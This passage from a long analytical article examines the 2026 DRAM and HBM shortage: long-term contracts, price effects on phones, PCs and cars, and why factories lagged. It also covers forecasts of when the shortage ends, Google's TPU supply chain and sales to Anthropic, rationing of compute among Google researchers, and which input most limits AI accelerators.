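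Customers responded by signing multi-year agreements. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]* report that prices can move with the market within agreed limits, and that buyers pay deposits so that they can't easily back out. Samsung had ten such agreements by late October and was negotiating with ten more customers. It had also sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

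SK Hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" until 2029, and many headlines repeated this. The company was counting orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. Those buyers may well sign, but some could still change their minds.

Some customers' plans to accept shorter HBM stacks, with eight layers of DRAM instead of twelve, are perhaps stronger evidence of a shortage. Companies wouldn't normally redesign an accelerator just to save a little money. SK Hynix said these customers would rather spread a limited supply over more accelerators, and that requests for its HBM were more than double what it could supply.

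Estimates of how much this cost AI companies vary widely. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Deloitte estimated 30% and 36% of their data centre investment, a slightly different total, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. TrendForce published its figure in August and has since lowered its forecast of memory sales, so 68% now looks too high.

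### Phones, PCs and cars

The shortage also raised prices for people who had no interest in AI. Memory usually makes up 15–20% of the cost of a phone's parts. Burch found that by February, rising memory prices had added around 25% to the cost of parts for a cheap phone and 10% for an expensive one. Makers of basic phones were likely to cut memory from 8 gigabytes to 4. Some PCs cost $800 to $1,500 more than they had in October 2025.

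Carmakers had a slightly different problem because many of their systems use DDR4 and other older kinds of DRAM, which the big memory makers were phasing out. Honda reportedly had to change its production schedule in January 2026. In June, a group of American trade associations representing carmakers, retailers, medical device manufacturers and others asked the Trump administration to address the shortage.

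### Why nobody had built the factories

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes years to build. Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejune Kim, told investors in July that more than three years pass between starting a factory and producing chips in it, so little new supply would arrive before 2028 (董, *三星电话会*). Deloitte estimates three to five years. Memory makers can add machines to existing factories only if there is free space in the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand, and they had little left.

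A memory maker would have had to commit to a new factory in 2022 or early 2023 to have it running by early 2026. A $15 billion investment was very hard to justify then. Memory sales were only about $92 billion in 2023, based on CSIS's figures of $165 billion for 2024 and growth of nearly 79% that year. By early 2023, ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, and hardly anybody was forecasting the $1 trillion of sales that Deloitte now expects for 2027.

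The makers were also wary of expanding because of what happened in earlier booms. Memory chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, so when prices rise, every maker has a reason to expand. The new factories then open at about the same time and prices collapse. Deloitte notes that past surges in demand pushed prices up for only 12 to 18 months, less than half the time it takes to build a factory. A maker that started building when a boom began could easily have opened its factory during the next slump.

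Even new factories add less supply than they used to. Samsung expects the next two generations of HBM to need larger chips and more layers of metal wiring, and SK Hynix says finer manufacturing no longer increases the number of bits per wafer as much as before. SK Hynix warned investors in its October call that more factories don't automatically mean more supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Memory makers have an interest in saying this, but the wafer ratios from SemiAnalysis are consistent with it.

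### Did somebody engineer the shortage?

Burch's analysis for Contrary suggests that the shortage may have been partly deliberate. In October 2025 news emerged that OpenAI had arranged with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month for Stargate, its data centre programme. That would be up to 10.8 million wafers over twelve months, but Burch estimated that Stargate needed only about 3 million. She wrote that the simplest explanation was that OpenAI was securing supplies well in advance. But she also raised the possibility that OpenAI and other AI companies were cornering the memory market so that phones and laptops would never have enough memory to run good AI models themselves, since models running on those devices would threaten the business of selling AI over the internet.

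Burch's calculation contains a mistake, though correcting it makes the gap larger. She assumed that Stargate would use three million Nvidia circuit boards, each carrying two GPUs, and that the memory on each board would take half a wafer (30% of a wafer for the HBM and 20% for ordinary DRAM). That makes 1.5 million wafers. She got 3 million because she multiplied the half wafer by the six million GPUs instead of the three million boards. Half a wafer may be too low, though. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, each board needs about two thirds of a wafer, and the total is about 2 million.

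The main weakness is the figure of 10.8 million wafers a year, which assumes that OpenAI wanted 900,000 a month. Burch quotes a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, who described OpenAI as "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". At the time of her analysis, Samsung and SK Hynix could together process about 1.3 million wafers a month. An order of 900,000 a month would have taken 69% of that, leaving very little for Nvidia, Google, Apple or others. OpenAI was clearly not receiving close to that many in 2026. If Kim meant 900,000 wafers for the whole year, the order would have been too small to fill Stargate, even by Burch's figures.

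The supposed motive is also odd. If OpenAI bought memory just to keep it out of phones, it would pay the full cost, while Google, Anthropic and every other company that sells AI online would share the benefit. Burch offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI planned this.

Ordinary stockpiling is much more plausible. Buyers who expect prices to double will buy early, and those who expect to receive half of an order have a reason to ask for twice as much. The OpenAI news may have done harm by frightening other companies into buying sooner, even if no extra wafers went to OpenAI. Early buying and over-ordering may also have inflated some of the demand that makers reported in 2026, including the requests for twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could supply. The deposits in the new contracts should discourage this, but only among customers who have signed.

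There is some evidence of stockpiling in flash storage. In late 2026, Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for storage drives, partly because they already had so many. The evidence for DRAM is weaker. In its pessimistic forecast, TrendForce assumes that buyers will start using up their stocks, so it evidently thinks they have some, but there is no public estimate, even a rough one, of how much.

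### Did the makers hold back?

The makers may also be limiting supply deliberately. Three companies control the market, so each can see that a little restraint keeps prices high, and they don't need a secret agreement to act on it. Suppose a maker has a third of the market and a profit margin of 80%. If it produces 1% more and the price stays the same, it earns extra profit worth about 0.8% of its revenue. But its extra output also raises world supply by a third of a percent, and if that lowers the price by more than about 0.8%, its profit falls. Expanding therefore reduces the maker's profit if a 1% increase in world supply cuts prices by more than about 2.4%.

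Memory prices may well be that sensitive during a shortage. Nobody can tell from the 2026 figures, because demand was rising at the same time, but the example shows why huge profits alone don't guarantee rapid expansion.

Some reports suggest that makers were limiting sales. In September Gerry Chen, general manager of the memory module maker Team Group, said suppliers were tightening deliveries as they signed more long-term contracts (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). In late October industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

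Total output was unlikely to be falling by nearly that much. The day after the second report, SK Hynix forecast that it would ship roughly 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. The makers were probably sending more of their chips to customers with long-term contracts, and companies like Team Group were getting what was left. That is a serious problem for a module maker, even if total output isn't falling.

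The makers' investment also counts against the theory, because companies that wanted to keep memory scarce for good would be foolish to spend this heavily. Deloitte expects the three to increase their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026. In June, Samsung and SK Hynix announced a new chipmaking hub in the southwest of South Korea, at a combined cost of 800 trillion won ($599 billion), according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung rake in a record $80.5* (2026).

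SK Hynix has said publicly that it plans to expand cautiously. It is building the shells of its new factories early, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, to avoid a glut. This is sensible for a company that has lived through several gluts, but it means supply will arrive later than it could.

Memory makers argue that they couldn't have added capacity sooner. This is convincing for 2026, because the decisions that mattered were made years earlier, but much less convincing for 2029, because the makers are still deciding how fast to fill the new factories. Stockpiling and caution probably made the shortage somewhat worse, but even without them, AI companies would have wanted far more HBM than the existing factories could make.

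### Forecasts of when it will end

By November 2026 almost everybody expected memory to stay tight through 2027, but forecasts for later years differed widely. Chen Li-bai, chairman of the Taiwanese module maker Adata, gave the longest forecast, saying in July that the shortage could last another decade (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*). TrendForce, at the other end, expects prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028, or a quarter earlier if server demand weakens badly (GeekRadar, 2026, *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does*).

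| Forecaster | What it expects | Main basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adata's chairman | Shortage for another decade | The AI boom has far to run | Sells memory modules |
| SK Hynix | Shortage through 2030 | Customers' plans, construction times, harder manufacturing | Sells memory, wants long contracts |
| Deloitte | Shortage until 2029 or 2030 | Three to five years to build factories | Sells advice to the industry |
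| Samsung | Still short in 2028 | Outside forecasts, construction times | Sells memory, wants long contracts |
| TrendForce | Prices falling from early 2028 | Buyers' orders and price negotiations | Sells market data |

Chen's forecast deserves the least weight. A module maker buys chips and sells them later in assembled modules, so it profits from its stock when prices rise, and it benefits if customers believe that waiting will cost them more. A decade is also long enough to build two or three rounds of new factories, so the shortage would last that long only if demand still exceeded supply after each round.

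The makers know more than anyone else about their own factories and order books. They also want customers to sign five-year contracts with deposits, and customers are much more likely to sign if they expect the shortage to last until 2030. Shareholders like long shortages too, and SK Hynix's shares rose by nearly 11% on the day of its October results. In February, Burch reported that SK Hynix expected the shortage to last until 2028, but by October the company had extended its forecast to 2030. Demand may really have grown that much, but a two-year change in eight months suggests the new date isn't very firm either.

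Deloitte's date can be reconstructed by adding the three to five years a factory takes to a 2026 start, which puts full production between 2029 and 2031. The calculation seems reasonable, but Deloitte says the date holds only if the big cloud companies keep wanting as much memory as they do now. Samsung based its forecast for 2028 partly on the views of market research firms, which also talk to Samsung, so the forecasts in the table are less independent than they look.

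TrendForce disagrees with the others mainly because it gives more weight to demand, which can change in a single quarter. Its analysts saw buyers grow more cautious from early in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), buyers worried that changes in US policy might slow the construction of data centres, and that Nvidia might become less willing to help finance neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI accelerators. Samsung replied that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market.

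So far the caution has hardly affected DRAM. Some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory in late 2026, but North American companies quickly bought most of what they gave up. TrendForce lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM sales to $1.15 trillion, which is still 69% more than in 2026. SK Hynix expects DRAM demand to grow about 25% by volume that year. If both are right, the average bit will cost around 35% more in 2027 than in 2026, even though prices will have stopped rising by the end of the year.

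A fall in prices would not necessarily mean that memory was plentiful. After a fourfold rise, prices could drop by half and still be twice as high as before. TrendForce's forecast of the first price fall is probably the best guide to when the shortage will start to ease, because the company has both buyers and sellers as customers and revises its figures every few weeks. A return to normal seems more plausible in 2029 or 2030, if AI companies keep spending.

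### New suppliers, tariffs and the next glut

The first new supply will come from factories that are nearly ready. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, mostly for HBM4, and the first factory at its Yongin site should start up in 2027. The hub in the southwest will open much later.

Chinese companies could also add supply, as they have in flash storage. YMTC shipped 14% of the world's flash in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, and has become more flexible on price. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, about a year before DRAM, though weaker orders and new factories elsewhere are also part of the reason. In DRAM, companies outside the big three together have less than 10% of production, and US export controls make it harder for the Chinese ones to catch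 up in HBM. For the next year or two, Chinese suppliers are more likely to help people who buy phones and PCs than companies that build AI accelerators.

A US tariff on imported memory would not shorten the shortage. It would raise the price for American buyers, including most of the big AI companies, and might persuade makers to build more factories in the United States, but those would take as long to build as any others. Even the possibility of a tariff can do damage. Burch argues that uncertainty over trade policy in the summer of 2025 led companies to run down their reserve stocks of memory, shortly before demand rose sharply.

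If all the planned factories open, the shortage could end in a glut, as memory shortages usually do. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis (Howell, 2026), lists overcapacity among the risks of the boom. South Korea's central bank has warned that the country depends too heavily on chips, which would make any AI downturn more painful.

Memory makers could face a glut even if AI doesn't collapse. If they build for demand to grow by 25% a year, it would almost double in three years. If it grew by 10% a year instead, they would end up with nearly 50% more capacity than they needed. Long-term contracts would protect them to some extent, but SK Hynix's cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and a customer with too much memory would certainly try to renegotiate. SK Hynix can limit its risk more cheaply by opening cleanrooms in stages, but this makes its customers wait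 longer for memory.

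## Why did Google run short when it designs its own chips?

Hassabis acknowledged that Google still depended on a few suppliers even though it designs its own chips. Google's own decisions may also have contributed to the shortage. Four months before Hassabis spoke to CNBC, Google had agreed to supply up to a million TPUs to Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a direct competitor of Google DeepMind. Some analysts mainly blame Google's decisions for leaving its researchers short.

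### Who makes what in a TPU

Google designs the part of a TPU that does the calculating. Its partner Broadcom, an American chip company, has done much of the remaining engineering since 2015. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, joined as a second partner in December 2025. TSMC manufactures the logic chips, and the memory makers supply the HBM.

Google didn't even buy that HBM itself. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026), Broadcom bought it and added 15–20% to the price. Google is changing this with the MediaTek chip, for which it buys the memory directly. The eighth generation of TPUs therefore has two supply chains:

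| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Design partner | Broadcom | MediaTek |
| Maker of the logic chips | TSMC | TSMC |
| HBM per accelerator | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Buyer of the HBM | Broadcom | Google |

(Counterpoint Research calls the MediaTek chip the 8t, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* and The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* both identify it as the inference chip.)

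At the prices TrendForce forecasts for HBM4 in 2027, 288 gigabytes would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700, so the 15–20% markup would add about $1,000 to $2,500 to each accelerator. The 8i uses the older HBM3E, so the real figures will be somewhat different. Buying directly saves Google the markup but doesn't increase the supply of HBM. It also came too late to help in February 2026. Production of the MediaTek chip wasn't due to start until late that year, and Google was still relying on Broadcom to find its memory when Hassabis gave his interview.

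It is unclear which memory maker Google depends on most. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025), which relays Korean press reports, says that SK Hynix led in the first half of 2025 and that Samsung overtook it after redesigning its DRAM to fix a heat problem. Other Korean reports from April 2026 still called SK Hynix Google's main HBM3E supplier. In September Herald Business wrote that the two were competing fiercely for that position. Either way, Google had few alternatives. SK Hynix said it would be difficult to increase deliveries to Google quickly, and Micron had only about a third of its Korean rivals' HBM capacity.

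### What Google gains from its own design

Designing its own chips saves Google a lot of money. Nvidia earns a large profit on its GPUs and most of the equipment around them, while Broadcom earns much less on TPUs. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimated that an Ironwood TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than an Nvidia GB200. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google pays roughly 38% less for the same peak computing power.

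Google also has more control over its supply than companies that rely on Nvidia. When GPUs are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers get them first, and a company that sells competing accelerators might reasonably worry that Nvidia would supply others before it.

Google designs its own chips, but it has to compete with Nvidia for the parts. A company that buys a GPU gets the HBM with it because Nvidia has already obtained the memory. Google and Broadcom have to obtain their own. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and that it had committed to large orders much earlier than Google or Amazon. According to Patel, TSMC also checked whether customers could get the other parts, including memory, before it promised them wafers, so Nvidia's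 early memory contracts helped it get logic chips as well.

Google also still uses Nvidia's chips. Patel said it has to install large numbers of GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. In the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chief executive Sundar Pichai described Nvidia GPUs more positively, as a "core part" of the range Google offers. Both explanations may be true, since many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and would want GPUs even if TPUs were plentiful.

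### Google's search for memory

Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025) cites two people briefed on the talks who said that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta approached Micron in October 2025 and offered to buy as much memory as it could deliver, at any price. Google's offer gave it less of an advantage because three equally rich companies had made the same one. SK Hynix announced that month that it had already sold all its chips for 2026.

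In December, Gülen (2025), in *Google fires senior procurement team over “impossible” HBM supply crunch*, reported that Google had asked SK Hynix and Micron for more HBM and that both had said it was impossible. Google then dismissed senior purchasing executives for failing to sign long-term supply agreements earlier. Gülen also reported that purchasing executives from Google, Microsoft and Meta were more or less living in South Korea while trying to close deals, and that a Microsoft executive had broken off talks with SK Hynix.

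Google quite likely had buyers in South Korea, but it is less certain that it fired any of them. Chen and Wang, in *Google reportedly fires procurement execs amid HBM supply crunch*, treat the dismissals as reported, not established. Telecomlive's *Analyst claims Microsoft and Google have told execs sent to South Korea* describes only a threat of dismissal, and attributes the story to an analyst at Citrini Research who was passing on other people's reports. Neither article names anyone who lost a job. The Reuters investigation, published the same week and based on almost 40 interviews, describes lobbying trips, but those were made by executives from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

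If the dismissals happened, they probably punished the wrong people. A buyer who asks for more HBM after the makers have sold the whole year's output will fail, however well they negotiate. The important decision was how much to order in the first half of 2025, and a purchasing manager would normally base that on the company's forecast of its own needs.

Google then tried to secure its supply for later years. TrendForce's *From Annual Deals to 3–5 Year LTAs* (2026) cites Korean reports that in April 2026 Google was negotiating agreements for ordinary DRAM, lasting three years with Samsung and five with SK Hynix. The SK Hynix deal might run for two more years if it included the next generation of HBM. The same month, Google signed a long-term agreement for Broadcom to develop and supply future TPUs. A separate agreement covers networking and other components until as late as 2031, according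 to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). In July, Samsung and Broadcom agreed to cooperate more closely on memory, chip manufacturing and packaging, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation*. These agreements should help Google in 2027 and later, but they came too late to increase TPU production in early 2026.

### A million TPUs for Anthropic

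Google was arranging to supply TPUs to a competitor while its own buyers were looking for memory. Google Cloud (2025) announced on 23 October 2025 that Anthropic would have access to up to a million TPUs. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, Anthropic valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and said it would bring well over a gigawatt of computing capacity into service in 2026.

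According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom would sell 400,000 of the million Ironwoods directly to Anthropic, in finished racks worth about $10 billion. Google Cloud would rent out the other 600,000 under contracts they estimated at $42 billion. When those contracts end, the rented TPUs become available to Google's researchers again, but the ones Anthropic owns do not.

A million Ironwoods hold HBM equal to between 4% and 5% of world demand in 2026, based on SemiAnalysis figures. That is a lot to promise another company in the same month that Google was asking for everything Micron could make.

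Anthropic (2026) announced that a second deal, made in April 2026, would give it multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom put its own part at about 3.5 gigawatts, two or three times the size of the entire first deal, and said the amount Anthropic uses will depend on its continued commercial success. Meta has also agreed to rent TPUs from Google.

Patel says Google sold the accelerators before it realised how badly it would need them. In the third quarter of 2025, he said, SemiAnalysis saw planned TPU production rise significantly, in several steps within six weeks. The rise was so abrupt that Google had to explain it to TSMC, and much of it was for Anthropic. Two of the main people on Anthropic's computing team had come from Google and saw the opportunity before Google did.

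Google's own demand then jumped. The image generator Nano Banana and the new Gemini 3 model brought in many users, and Patel estimates that Gemini's revenue rose from almost nothing early in the year to an annual rate of $5 billion in the fourth quarter. Google's leaders went back to TSMC for more chips, but TSMC said it was sold out and could add perhaps 5–10% for 2026. According to Patel, some people at DeepMind reacted to the Anthropic sale with "This is insane. Why did we do this?"

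TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that TPU production would reach 5 million in 2027. If production had already been that high in 2026, an extra 10% would have been 500,000 TPUs, half of what Google had promised Anthropic.

Patel acknowledged the limits of this account, calling it "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data centres. The firm earns its money by selling such data, which gave him a reason to make it sound revealing. Google and Anthropic both confirmed the million TPUs, but Patel inferred what Google's executives knew and when.

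Patel's account also conflicts somewhat with earlier SemiAnalysis reporting. In November 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that Google's main bottleneck was electrical power, partly because agreeing a contract with a new data centre company could take up to three years. In March he said the opposite, that Google didn't have enough TPUs to fill its buildings. The bottleneck may well have changed in the meantime, as Google was buying land and power very aggressively by then. But the discrepancy suggests that outside analysts can't see Google's constraints as clearly as their confident tone implies.

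*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in August, gave a more precise estimate of the sales. It calculated that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would be sold directly to Anthropic. That excludes the hundreds of thousands Anthropic already rented and the many hundreds of thousands more that Google had promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta. It argued that Google had made a worse bargain than Meta and SpaceX, which also rent out accelerators but can take them back for their own researchers.

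### Researchers in the queue

The best evidence of the shortage's effects inside Google is Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (May 2026). Current and former employees told Bloomberg that computing power went mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors" inside the company.

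Andrew Dai's case is the clearest. In the summer of 2025, Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough computing power at Google. He left and founded a company, Elorian, to work on the problem.

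Dai also said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up on their work altogether.

When Anna Goldie was preparing to leave DeepMind to start a company, Google offered her more computing power to stay, so it could evidently find accelerators for a researcher it badly wanted to keep. She left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million and, she says, has about as much computing power as Google had offered her. She complained more about control, since at Google she had needed permission from what she described as ten layers of management.

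Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and later Gemini, left Google in 2024 because he thought it was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. He and his co-founder believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, would be the next big advance, but Google wasn't clearly committed to it at the time.

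All three founded start-ups, and start-ups benefit from telling investors and recruits that big laboratories don't give good ideas enough resources. People who got all the TPUs they wanted probably didn't contact Bloomberg. Still, the three founders' accounts are specific, and Bloomberg also spoke to current employees.

The dates make it hard to blame memory, because memory prices only began to climb in September 2025. Google paused research projects in 2024, Antonoglou left the same year, and Dai gave up on his idea in the summer of 2025. The Anthropic deals can't explain the 2024 pause either. Researchers at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, also had to ration computing power. They received credits to spend on chips at prices that moved with demand, and Goldie recalled people borrowing their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on holiday.

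### Google's reply

Google told Bloomberg that it divides its computing power through a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of today's users and customers against long-term research. Pichai has said that the company's leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the most advanced models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do." He has also said, "We are compute constrained in the near term."

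On the July earnings call, executives said that TPUs go first to developing the most advanced AI, and that the company then balances its other internal needs against those of customers, according to the summary in Alphabet's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google was also renting capacity from outside companies such as SpaceX to serve large customers in the meantime, despite the expense.

This doesn't really contradict the former researchers, because a laboratory can provide enough computing power for its main model and still leave many of its researchers waiting. Google promised to protect the development of its most advanced models, which may not include a project on board games or a new kind of visual reasoning. Dai said that people who wanted more computing power learned to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini.

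It also fits what Hassabis told CNBC. If Google prioritized its biggest training runs, an executive could honestly say that the shortage was constraining research only "a little bit", while researchers who wanted to test less conventional ideas would have described the constraint as more serious.

Google's own users were short of capacity too, but their use of its models was still growing quickly. Pichai said on a call in July that Google remained "supply-constrained". On the same call, Alphabet (2026) reported that its models were processing 22 billion tokens a minute for developers and companies that connect to them directly, up nearly 40% from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The company had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so a lack of money wasn't holding it back.

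The sales were also very profitable. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1 billion. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it benefits if Claude does well on Google's chips. An executive running the whole company could reasonably decide that these gains justified some delay to DeepMind's research.

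### The change of leadership in August

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. Three other prominent researchers went with him.

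In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on the future of AGI and on science. Neither blamed a shortage of chips, and Pichai listed "world-class compute" among Google's strengths. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that several leading researchers had already gone to competitors and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind, a delay that some people at the company blamed partly on low morale.

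Kan and colleagues saw the change as a victory for Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, in a struggle with DeepMind over accelerators. They wrote that Google would keep releasing models but that its odds of having the best one again had "dropped to zero". Their reasons included the TPU sales, slow decision-making and the loss of talented staff.

Google's chance of catching up was clearly above zero, because in October Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it tests. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google had started training Gemini 4 by July, in what Pichai called its "most ambitious" run of this kind so far, so it evidently still had enough TPUs for that, despite everything it had sold.

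Gemini 4's success is much weaker evidence that researchers on other projects had enough TPUs. They may even have had fewer because of Gemini 4, as happened during the large training run in 2024.

### Do the two explanations compete?

Selling accelerators harms a company's researchers only if it can't replace them. Suppose Google expects 100 TPUs and sells 20 of them. In a normal market, it orders 20 more and its researchers hardly notice. If the suppliers can add only 5 to 10, as Patel says TSMC could for 2026, Google is left with 85 to 90. If it also protects its users and existing customers, research has to absorb the whole loss of 10 to 15. A research group that had been expecting 30 would lose between a third and a half of its TPUs. (The 100, the 20 and the 30 are invented, and Google could equally have protected its researchers and made its users wait.)

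The sales therefore made the shortage worse, and the shortage made the Anthropic deal a problem when it would otherwise have been ordinary business. Google would have been short of HBM even without the deal, but it might have had more room to decide who went without.

Google might not have had much more capacity without the Anthropic deal, though. In Patel's account, Google ordered much of the extra production because Anthropic wanted it. Without the deal, Google might never have reserved those wafers, and TSMC would probably have sold them to someone else, most likely Nvidia. The HBM would probably have gone to other buyers too. On this reading, Google's mistake was to order too little for itself in mid-2025, and cancelling the Anthropic deal would have helped only if Google had kept the order. The commitment described in the August estimate is harder to excuse, because Google knew how scarce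 TPUs were when it agreed to the second deal in April 2026 and still committed a large part of its 2027 production.

Limited memory and the limits on logic chips that Patel described seem to better explain the shortage Google's users experienced. The researchers' complaints have more to do with how Google chose to divide what it had, since some of the complaints predate the shortage. Nobody outside Google can quantify this because it doesn't publish how many TPUs it receives or what share DeepMind gets.

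The sales matter much less for AI as a whole. Anthropic uses the TPUs it gets from Google to train and run Claude, much as Google would have used them for Gemini. If Google had kept them all, DeepMind would have had more computing power and Anthropic less, but the industry would have had the same number of accelerators and the same amount of HBM.

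## Was memory the tightest limit on AI?

The industry as a whole needs at least five things to put an accelerator to work: a logic chip, HBM, packaging (the step that joins the two), a data centre to house the accelerator, and electricity to run it. It needs them in more or less fixed proportions, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. The total is therefore a minimum:

accelerators in use = the smallest number that any one input would allow on its own

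Suppose that in one year there are enough logic chips for 100,000 accelerators, HBM for 95,000, packaging for 105,000 and power for 98,000. Only 95,000 accelerators will run. If the memory makers then deliver 10% more HBM, there is enough for 104,500, but the power runs out at 98,000. The extra 10% of memory has produced only 3% more accelerators, and any further HBM is useless until somebody builds a power station. (These numbers are invented.)

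Chip designers can partly work around a memory shortage by fitting less memory to each accelerator, and cloud companies can do so by keeping old accelerators running for longer. The tightest input can also differ between companies. Patel says Google had data centre space in early 2026 but too few TPUs to fill it. A company whose data centre is late has chips but nowhere to install them, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, expensive chips sit in warehouses if the grid can't power them.

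### What a gigawatt of accelerators takes

Companies usually measure AI data centres by the electricity the equipment draws. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To fill one gigawatt with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, Patel calculated in his March 2026 interview, manufacturers need about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and the smaller number is the newer one.)

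He then worked out how many lithography machines that takes. The finest patterns on a wafer require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore needs about three and a half machines for a year. Those machines cost around $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs around $50 billion.

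DRAM accounts for nearly three quarters of the wafers in this calculation, but 3 nm logic accounts for more than half of the EUV passes.

Patel's figures can also help compare the supply of each input. Chiam and colleagues estimated that smartphone makers would take 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that phones and ordinary processors together would take about 40% of the total. That implies a total of at least about 1.1 million wafers. Burch's figure of 1.3 million DRAM wafers a month for Samsung and SK Hynix comes to 15.6 million a year. Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines.

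| Input | Needed for 1 GW of Rubin | Existing in 2026 | Gigawatts a year if AI took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 wafers | At least 1.1 million wafers a year | 20 or more |
| DRAM | 170,000 wafers | About 15.6 million wafers a year, without Micron | About 92 |
| EUV machines | 3.5 machines | 250–300 machines | 71–86 |

Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026. Much of that would use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which TSMC makes on an older process, so the first row isn't an upper limit on the year's total. AI also wouldn't get all of the world's DRAM. But the shortages of memory and 3 nm capacity do look different in kind. The world had plenty of DRAM capacity, but most of it was serving other customers or would have taken time and money to convert to HBM. There was far less 3 nm capacity to take from other customers. Chiam and colleagues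 expected AI to use just under 60% of it in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

### Memory or logic?

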